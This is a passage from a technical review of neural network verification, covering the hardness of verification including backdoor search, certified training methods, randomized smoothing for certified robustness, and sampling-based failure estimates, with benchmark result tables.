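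When only the input x is unknown, each layer multiplies it by known numbers, so everything stays linear once the neurons' states are fixed. One can then guess the states and solve a linear program. This method no longer works when the weights are unknown, because two neurons in a row with weights w1 and w2 output w1·w2·x, which is a product of unknowns. The resulting polynomial equations can also have irrational solutions such as √2, which can't be written exactly as a fraction.

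Wurm finds that backdoors add another kind of difficulty. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, such as giving a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. To find one, a verifier has to search over possible triggers and determine, for each, whether it works on every input. If the trigger's values come from a finite list, this problem is one level above ordinary verification in a standard ranking of difficulty. Under a common conjecture, no polynomial number of robustness checks can settle it in general. Verifying monotonicity, by contrast, is no harder than verifying an ordinary output limit.

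### Why verifiers succeed so often anyway

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it is consistent with α,β-CROWN settling 94% of the main track. Unless P = NP, every exact method is slow on some networks, but those may be as artificial as SAT ReLU. The theorems do not show how common hard networks are among those that people train and want to verify.

Much of the difference comes from unstable neurons, the only ones a verifier may have to split on. For inputs close to a single image, most neurons of a trained network are often stable, but in the encoding above, a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses gives 630 hidden neurons, 530 of them unstable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a way to detect neurons that become stable during the search. It leaves the network unchanged, whereas earlier methods trained or modified networks to have more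 stable neurons.

### Adding unstable neurons on purpose

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, replaces stable neurons with pairs of unstable ones without changing the network's function or whether the property holds. This tests how much unstable neurons matter more cleanly than comparing different networks, which also differ in other ways.

But the bounds get worse. In the earlier example, where z lies between 1 and 3, the original neuron's output is exactly z. After the replacement, the upper and lower lines with slope 1/2 only bound the output between z − 1/2 and z + 1/2. Many such errors can add up, and a verifier may have to split to remove them.

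The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances, based on 20 tasks from older benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues appear to list each original task first, followed by five rewritten versions, which had three times the original's time limit. The property is true for 16 of the 20 tasks. The table shows how many of these each tool proved.

| Tool | Originals, of 16 | Rewritten, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 80 |
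| Vibecheck | 16 | 80 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 68 |
| PyRAT | 16 | 54 |
| Bright | 15 | 43 |
| SuperSimple | 13 | 15 |

On one task, PyRAT proved the original in 2 seconds but took 4, 7, 18, 100 and 61 seconds on the five rewritten versions. NeuralSAT's time rose from 11 to 113 seconds, and Bright proved the original in 2 seconds but none of the rewritten versions. On another task, PyRAT proved the original in 2 seconds but timed out on all five rewritten versions. But on some tasks, the times hardly changed for any of these three tools, probably because the looser bounds were still tight enough.

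α,β-CROWN took about 0.4 seconds to find each counterexample in both the original and rewritten networks. This is expected, because a search that runs the network and follows its gradient depends on the function the network computes, not on how many neurons it has.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also proved most of the rewritten properties about as fast as the originals. The largest clear slowdown for α,β-CROWN was from 16 to 65 seconds. They may have better bounds, split more efficiently, or simplify the added pairs of neurons before they start, and the competition results don't show which. In any case, the number of unstable neurons alone doesn't determine the running time. It limits how many cases a verifier might have to check, while the quality of its bounds determines how many it actually checks.

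## Image classifiers trained to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it so that most of its neurons are stable and its bounds are tight. The six image classifiers behind the competition benchmark Challenging Certified Training were trained this way. Konstantin Kaulen used the same networks in the tests of α,β-CROWN described earlier, which allowed 1,000 seconds per image. All six use a seven-layer convolutional design called CNN-7, and three of them use a wider version of it. Four sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into 10 classes, and two sort slightly larger ones from TinyImageNet into 200.

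### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For an image of class c, the usual loss is

ln(1 + the sum of e^(yi − yc) over all other classes i),

where yi is the score of class i. The loss is close to 0 when class c leads by a wide margin, and it grows steadily as another class moves ahead.

*Certified training* replaces each difference yi − yc by an upper limit ui that holds for every input within ε of the image:

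interval-bound loss = ln(1 + the sum of e^(ui) over all other classes i).

The limits usually come from interval bounds, so researchers call the method interval bound propagation (IBP). If every limit uᵢ is negative, the intervals are enough to prove the network robust at this image. Because the limits depend on the weights through ordinary arithmetic, the training program can compute a gradient and change the weights to improve the worst case.

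Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's score leads the other's by 2 on the original image. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. If the intervals guarantee only that the lead is at least −3, the interval-bound loss is ln(1 + e³), or 3.05. Training can lower this loss by raising the lead on the original image or by shrinking the interval around that lead, which extends 5 to either side.

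The width of the interval depends on the size of the weights. A neuron with weights 3 and −2 turns inputs that vary by ±0.1 into a sum that varies by ±0.5. Müller, Eckert and colleagues found in *Certified Training* (2022) that most layers of weights widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. The loss therefore pushes the weights towards small values, which makes the network less responsive to fine detail that would help it classify images correctly. To keep training stable, developers usually start with ε = 0 and increase it gradually.

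### Mixing in an attack

*Adversarial training* uses projected gradient descent to search the region for an input with a high loss, then trains on that input. In the example, an attack might reduce the lead to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The true worst-case loss is between 0.47 and 3.05, because the attack may miss the worst input and the intervals include outputs that can't occur.

MTL-IBP, the method Kaulen used for all six classifiers, takes a weighted average of the two:

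loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval-bound loss.

(This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) With α = 0.01 the loss in the example is 0.50, and with α = 0.5 it is 1.76. Increasing α makes the trained network easier to verify, until even interval bounds can do it, but the network also makes more mistakes on unaltered images. The best value depends on the strength of the verifier and the size of the region. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, reports the best balance on CIFAR-10 with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for changes of up to 2/255, and around 0.5 for changes of up to 8/255.

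SABR, an earlier method by Müller and colleagues, also combines attacks and intervals. It uses an attack to find an input, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that input, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the region. If the box is a tenth as wide as the region, the intervals start out ten times narrower. Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP gives a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss, but training doesn't need one, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

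Müller and colleagues attributed SABR's success partly to a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this by comparing several training losses with tighter estimates from branch and bound. The most accurate losses did not reliably give the best networks. At 2/255 the best networks came from losses that overestimated the worst-case loss on average, and at 8/255 from losses that underestimated it. They concluded that it mattered more whether the loss could be tuned anywhere between a pure attack and pure intervals.

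### Why looser bounds often train better

One would expect CROWN's tighter bounds to be better for training too, but they often do worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same handwritten-digit network with several bounding methods and a permitted change of 0.3 per pixel. Intervals gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, CROWN 70.2% and a zonotope method 69.8%. (*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.)

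Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method's bounds are always tighter than another's, the best possible weights for the tighter method certify at least as many images. When tighter bounds give worse results, training must therefore be failing to find those weights. They offer two reasons for this failure.

One problem is that some bounds jump when a parameter changes slightly. CROWN's simple rule for the lower line switches the slope from 0 to 1 as soon as u exceeds −l. Adding a constant b to both weighted sums in the small network puts them between −2 + b and 2 + b. With b = −0.01, the slope is 0 and the lower limit on y is 0. With b = 0.01, the slope is 1 and the lower limit falls to −1.98. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect it. The interval limits change much less, with the lower one staying at 0 and the upper one going from 3.98 to 4.02.

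The other reason is sensitivity. Zonotope bounds change continuously with the weights, but in a complicated way, so a gradient is a good guide only for very small steps. Earlier researchers had suggested that tight bounds make the optimisation too hard or restrict the network too much. Jovanović and colleagues' explanation is more specific and fits the methods they compared, but it hasn't produced an easy remedy. When they changed a bounding method to remove one weakness, they often made another worse.

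### The six classifiers

Ladner and colleagues reproduce Kaulen's results. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
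| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Ordinary training commonly gives more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although usually with larger networks, but hardly any of those answers come with a proof. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran three verifiers on 25 CIFAR-10 ReLU networks from earlier research, which had been trained in various ways. The tests used 100 images per network and a permitted change of 0.012, or about 3/255. The verifiers found counterexamples for 2,262 of the 2,500 tasks and proved only 102.

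### What the timeouts cost, and what they hide

Of Kaulen's 60,000 verification tasks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit without an answer. Together they took about 830 hours, or nearly five weeks of continuous computing. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounts for almost half of that time.

The timeouts are concentrated at 2/255 because branch and bound is needed most there. For De Palma and colleagues' original MTL-IBP network at this distance, fast bounds alone gave a certified accuracy of 51%, and branch and bound raised it to 63%. At 8/255 it added less than one percentage point, because training with a larger α had produced a network that fast bounds alone could verify almost as well.

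Timeouts also affect which network looks better. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) counts only inputs for which the verifier proves robustness, so a timeout lowers certified accuracy just as a counterexample does. At 2/255, the narrower CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. But if every unfinished task were provable, the narrower network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%.

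A wrongly classified image is its own counterexample, so the timeouts should all be on images that the network classifies correctly. In that case, α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for about 10.9% of the test images with the narrower network and 10.8% with the wide one. The wide network therefore has lower certified accuracy only because it has more timeouts, despite its slightly higher standard accuracy. If more than about 74% of the unfinished tasks were provable for each network, the wide one would have the higher certified accuracy, but nobody knows what the true share is.

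Kaulen and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per image when comparing network designs, and they caution that a short limit may favour smaller networks. Short limits worked well, however, for comparing training settings on a single design. They searched through many settings for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and fully verified the ten networks with the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. The search took 237 hours and the verification about 1,300 hours. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the verification to 208 hours, and the top-ranked networks stayed nearly the same. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

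The competition benchmark instead uses the slow cases to test verifiers. Of its 60 tasks, 18 had timed out in Kaulen's runs and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

### The best results so far

Two other 2026 works report results close to those of the six classifiers. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a "student" network to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer while also minimising a mixture similar to that of MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six training runs. Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned existing methods more thoroughly and found that earlier researchers had often used poor settings.

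The table gives standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in per cent. Where there are several networks, it shows the one with the highest certified accuracy.

| Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six classifiers | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.9 / 28.4 |
| De Palma | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
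| SortNet (2022) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

For pixel changes of up to 8/255, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has hardly improved for years. Kaulen and colleagues got 35.4% with plain interval training, the oldest method they tested. SortNet does better, but it is not a ReLU network. Its design guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the leading score is more than 2ε ahead of the others, changing each pixel by up to ε cannot alter the answer, because the leader can fall and a rival can rise by at most ε each.

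Checking this takes one run of the network, whereas α,β-CROWN needed an average of 47 seconds per image for Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such designs, points out that nearly every ordinary network also has some limit on how fast its output can change. The difficulty is knowing that limit and making it small enough for a useful guarantee. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that SortNet is less competitive for small changes, as the table also shows.

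Published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to compare their results with earlier ones. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results on the test images were almost always worse.

### Is the accuracy worth giving up?

Certified training gives up a lot of accuracy for protection against tiny changes. At 8/255, the best of the six classifiers misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary images, and its guarantee covers only changes of up to about 3% of the brightness scale. It doesn't cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign. Adversarial training loses less accuracy and stands up better to the attacks that researchers have tried. De Palma's comparison of teachers and students on CIFAR-10 shows this, although the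 certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

| Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher (adversarial training) | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | student (certified training) | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | teacher (adversarial training) | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | student (certified training) | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

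Researchers who use certified training reply that accuracy under attack is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. De Palma and colleagues point out that defences which looked strong have failed against new or stronger attacks, and that a proof rules out any successful attack within the region it covers. The teacher may be robust on many more images than the verifier could prove, but nobody can tell which ones.

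This is a reasonable case at 2/255, where the student loses less than seven points of accuracy and nearly two thirds of the images gain a proof. It is much weaker at 8/255, where the student loses 23 points and still has no proof for almost two thirds of the images. De Palma writes that verifiability "still comes at a significant cost in standard performance". The loss of accuracy is greater on harder tasks. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, his best method classified 28.6% of the images correctly and certified 14.1%, for changes of only 1/255.

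## An image classifier with added noise: guarantees from sampling

Certified training has worked best on small images. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder because networks usually take each photograph as 150,528 inputs (224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave guarantees for ImageNet without analysing the network's layers. Its method, *randomized smoothing*, turns the network into a new classifier that makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

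The noise is Gaussian. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets its own normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ. If f is the original network, the *smoothed classifier* g is

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give to x + noise.

### From a vote to a distance

Suppose f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's theorem is that g then answers A for every image closer to x than

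R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.841 and 2 for p = 0.977. So a larger majority gives a larger radius, and more noise does too if the majority doesn't shrink.

"Closer" refers to Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within a distance of 1, one pixel can change by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

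The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design, even one on someone else's server.

Sampling can protect against an attacker even though random samples rarely hit adversarial examples, because inputs that the noise rarely produces have little influence on the vote. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the vote stays the same.

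### The worst classifier for a given vote

To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible f, given only that class A gets a share p of the noise cloud around x. When an opponent moves the image by δ, the cloud moves with it. The worst f is the one that gives A the smallest share of the new cloud.

1. Compare how likely each point is in the new cloud and in the old one. This ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ.
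2. The worst f has to give A a share p of the old cloud but as little as possible of the new one. It therefore assigns A the points where the ratio is lowest, which lie on the side away from δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about telling two distributions apart, uses the same reasoning.
3. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
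4. A's share of the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of δ. This stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if p = 0.841, the image is one σ from the boundary, where the vote is tied.

No formula based on p alone can guarantee a radius larger than R, because a network with this flat boundary would change its answer just beyond R. A real network usually has a more complicated boundary, so its smoothed version may be robust far beyond R.

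Later researchers found a second proof. If h(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to class A, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance that x moves. Its value at the original input is at least Φ⁻¹(p), and it must fall to 0 before A loses its majority, so x must move a distance of at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p). SortNet's guarantee rests on a similar limit, which comes from the network's design instead of from added noise.

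### One hundred thousand noisy copies

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. It first classifies a small sample, typically 100 noisy copies, to guess the top class. Then it draws a much larger fresh sample, counts how often that class comes up, and calculates a lower limit for p. If this limit is 1/2 or less, the program abstains.

Take σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, all of which get the same answer. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p^100,000. For an error probability of 0.001, the lower limit is the p that makes this equal to 0.001:

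p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this number is 3.81, so R = 0.5 × 3.81 = 1.91. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit for p | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

When the vote is unanimous, going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as long and enlarges R by only 14%. The gain is even smaller when the vote isn't unanimous. If 99% of the copies agree, R increases from 1.15 to 1.16.

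The table also shows that each combination of σ and sample size has a maximum radius. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, no image can get a radius above 1.60, however robust the classifier is.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to g. The original network f may still have an adversarial example very close to x, so the method does not protect anyone who runs f once, without the noise and the vote.

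The guarantee can also be wrong. With the usual settings, the chance that an unlucky sample gives too large a radius is at most 0.1% per image. *LipNeXt* (2026), which instead scales networks with built-in limits to billions of parameters, calls even this too uncertain for security-critical uses and points out that a lower error probability requires more samples. But it doesn't require many more, so the chance of error is a less serious drawback than the number of runs. In the example above, reducing the error probability to one in a million lowers R from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the sample restores it.

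Even a prediction without a radius needs many runs of the network. With σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An opponent can exploit these abstentions by changing an image by slightly less than R, which can't alter g's answer but may bring the vote so close to a tie that the program abstains.

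### ImageNet in 2019

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph typically has a Euclidean length of about 194, roughly 100 times the radius in the example. A network trained without such noise usually can't recognise anything in the noisy photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet classifier smoothed with σ = 0.5 classified only 0.4% of the images correctly. Training on noisy images raised this to 56.5%.

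Cohen and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on noisy photographs. They tested it on 500 images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying each image took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier used smoothing on ImageNet with a looser formula, and had certified only 16% of images at a radius of 0.5. Smoothing was then the only method that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

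The table also shows the main trade-off, which is between radius and accuracy. A larger radius needs more noise, and noise hides the details that distinguish one class from another. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered standard accuracy by 23 points.

### Removing the noise first

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a noise-removing network in front of it. The guarantee covers the combined networks' vote over noisy copies of the input, not the original classifier. With specially trained denoisers, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 33% at a radius of 0.5, lower than Cohen and colleagues had achieved.

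Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) greatly improved the results in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from training images at many noise levels. At each level, the training program multiplies the image by √a and adds noise multiplied by √(1 − a), where a falls as the noise increases. To denoise a copy with noise σ, one picks the level at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the copy by √a, and uses the model to estimate the clean image.

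An image generator repeats this step hundreds of times. Carlini and colleagues ran it only once, which was faster and gave the classifier better images. They suspect that repeating the step destroys information, because each repetition adds a little noise and the denoiser has to fill the gaps with invented details.

"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" combined two existing networks, a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, without further training. It certified 71.1% of the images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points more than the best earlier method, but only 13.1% at a radius of 3, where some older methods reached more than 20%.

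### Results since 2025

A diffusion model makes every noisy run slower. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to handle the noise and classify the image. It first learns to represent a noisy image and a slightly less noisy version of it in nearly the same way, and then learns the classes. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image, it takes 6 seconds per image, compared with almost four minutes for Carlini and colleagues' method on the same hardware.

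Another approach chooses the noise level, σ, separately for each image. The theorem assumes that σ stays the same, but an opponent's change to the image might also change the choice of σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities are added. Sun and colleagues formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean. On CIFAR-10, choosing σ raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

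The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs and certified accuracy at three radii, in per cent.

| Source | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, 6 seconds per image | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network, 101 seconds | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
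| Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

Lei and colleagues' deeper network beats the original diffusion denoising results of Carlini and colleagues only at radii of 1.5 and above. Lei and colleagues report beating diffusion denoising at every radius, but that comparison is with their own rerun of the method, which used a weaker classifier and certified 61.0% at a radius of 0.5.

Sun and colleagues' figures look low partly because they all come from one system, while the other rows use the best noise level for each radius. A user has to choose the noise level before knowing how large the attack will be. With σ fixed at 0.5 and 10,000 copies, diffusion denoising certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 2.0, because the largest radius it can certify with those settings is 1.60. Choosing σ for each image certified about four percentage points fewer at 0.5, but 17%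 at 2.0.

### Cheaper sampling

The simplest way to save time is to use fewer copies. When Lei and colleagues cut the number of copies for their smaller network from 100,000 to 10,000, the time fell from 53 to 6 seconds, and certified accuracy fell by at most one point at any radius they tested.

Another option is to stop early when the vote is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses *confidence sequences*, limits that hold at all sample sizes at once, so the program can stop at any point. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance to be misled by luck. In Lin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, stopping early this way cut the time from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds per image and left certified accuracy practically unchanged. Many images still need thousands of runs.

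The same runs can also give a larger radius. The formula R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) assumes that all the other votes go to a single class. If the top class has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, a version of the theorem that uses both numbers gives a radius of 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ. But with 1,000 classes, the program has to compute upper limits on the probabilities of all the other classes that hold at the same time, which makes each limit looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this loss by computing the limits as if there were only three to five classes, without additional runs of the network.

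Some faster methods don't give the same guarantee. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a formula. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, derive how its outputs would vary under noise, and sample from that distribution. This takes 10.8 seconds per image, and they describe the result as a formal guarantee. But their method reports 67.0% for the ordinary classifier that got 0.4% right when they actually added noise, so it must be describing a different classifier from the smoothed one. The linear approximation is good only for small noise, and a length of 194 is too large. The radii are better read as estimates, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them.

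*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a quicker test, such as checking whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using a separate set of typical images. On ImageNet, at a small radius of 0.14, 56% of the images passed the quicker test, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The quicker method needed 51 runs per image, including 50 to choose the label, while full smoothing needed 2,000.

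The faster test guarantees that, on average, it will approve at most 5% of future inputs here despite an attack having changed the answer. This is much weaker than limiting the chance of error to 0.1% for each image. The errors could all fall on one class. The limit also assumes that attacked images resemble typical ones, so an opponent who can choose which photograph to alter may cause errors more than 5% of the time.

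### Changes to every pixel

Most of the guarantees in earlier sections hold when every input changes by up to ε. If all d inputs change by ε, the Euclidean distance is ε·√d, so a radius of R covers changes of up to R/√d to every input. For ImageNet, √d is 388. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of only a third of a brightness step, and the radius of 1.91 from the unanimous vote covers 1.25 steps.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a large class of noise distributions, the guaranteed change per input shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so no other noise in this class can improve on it. With noise spread evenly over a cube, the guarantee shrinks faster, as 1/d.

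*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a similar limit for Euclidean distance, in which the radius is at most 5/√d times the typical length of the noise. The length of Gaussian noise is about σ·√d, so the limit is about 5σ for an image of any size. The radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows only if the total length of the noise stays the same.

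For photographs, the guaranteed change per pixel may not have to shrink as resolution rises. Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution version of the same picture remains recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and their noise partly averages out. If σ could grow in proportion to √d, the guaranteed change per pixel would stay constant. But this helps only when the extra pixels repeat information, and at a given resolution more noise still reduces accuracy.

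The results depend on how large a change the guarantee must cover. On CIFAR-10, changes of 2/255 to every value correspond to a distance of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at the slightly larger distance of 0.5, with 91.2% accuracy on unaltered images. The best classifier from certified training had almost the same certified accuracy at 2/255 but was nearly eight points less accurate on unaltered images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Carlini and colleagues' classifier had also learned from a much larger image collection. For changes of 8/255, which correspond to a distance of 1.74, smoothing does much worse than certified training. The best smoothing method in Sun and colleagues' comparison certified 8.8% of images at 1.75, while certified training reached 35.5% at 8/255.

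On ImageNet, smoothing gives better results than deterministic methods for changes of about one brightness step. Lei and colleagues certified 40.0% of images at a distance of 1.5, which covers changes of just under 1/255 to every pixel value. De Palma's deterministic method certified 14.1% for changes of 1/255, on a version of ImageNet with much smaller images.

### Smoothing and deterministic bounds

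| | Smoothing | Bounds with branch and bound | Networks with a built-in limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee applies to | the vote over noisy copies | the network itself | the network itself |
| Chance of error | usually 0.1% per image | none, if the program is correct | none, if the program is correct |
| Regions | mainly Euclidean balls | boxes and many other shapes | balls in the measure the design uses |
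| Cost of a guarantee | usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs | under a second to hours | one run |
| Restrictions on the network | must recognise noisy inputs | few enough unstable neurons, tight enough bounds | special design |

Smoothing takes a lot of computation, but the amount is predictable. Doubling the number of parameters in the network roughly doubles the time per run and leaves the number of runs unchanged. The running time of branch and bound can vary by a factor of thousands, depending on the image.

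Networks with a built-in limit have been less accurate. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which such a network certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14 with one run per image, while their smoothed classifier certified 56.1% with 2,000 runs. The two networks had different designs, so the method accounts for only part of the gap.

Smoothing also covers fewer properties than a general verifier. In its usual form, it shows only that a classifier's answer stays the same near one input. It can't prove the ACAS Xu properties, which cover wide regions and concern the original networks, not a vote over their outputs on noisy sensor readings. When it abstains, it doesn't provide a counterexample, so the user can't tell whether a small change to the input would change the answer or the vote was just too close.

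## Sampling tools: estimating how often a network fails

Randomized smoothing uses samples to give a guarantee about a vote over noisy inputs. Sampling can also estimate how often the original network breaks a property within a region. This requires only running the network, so it works for networks of almost any size or design. Three tools in the 2026 competition can do this. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, uses only sampling and optimisation. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, normally compute sets that contain every possible output, but have a sampling mode for networks too large for that.

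### What a series of passed tests shows

Suppose the network fails for a share p of the inputs in the region, and we test n inputs drawn independently at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were larger than 3/n, that probability would be less than e⁻³, or 5%. So if all n tests pass, we have 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n.

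Showing with 95% confidence that a network's failure rate is below 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion. At a thousand tests per second, these take three seconds and 35 days. Raising the confidence adds comparatively few tests. For the 10⁻³ limit, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests and 99.9% takes about 6,900.

For the small network, the property y ≤ 1.9 fails only along one edge of the square, where x1 is close to 1. About 2.6% of the inputs give a y above 1.9, so 100 random tests miss them all about 7% of the time. Someone who saw 100 passes could correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 3%, but not that the property holds.

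### Evenly spread points and optimisation

SobolBox takes its points from a *Sobol sequence*, a list designed to fill a box more evenly than random points do, without clumps or gaps. If we divide an input's range into 64 equal parts, the first 64 points have exactly one value in each part. In the small network, one of these points must have an x1 of at least 0.96875, which makes y at least 1.9375. The 64 points therefore always include a counterexample to y ≤ 1.9, whereas 64 random points would include none 19% of the time.

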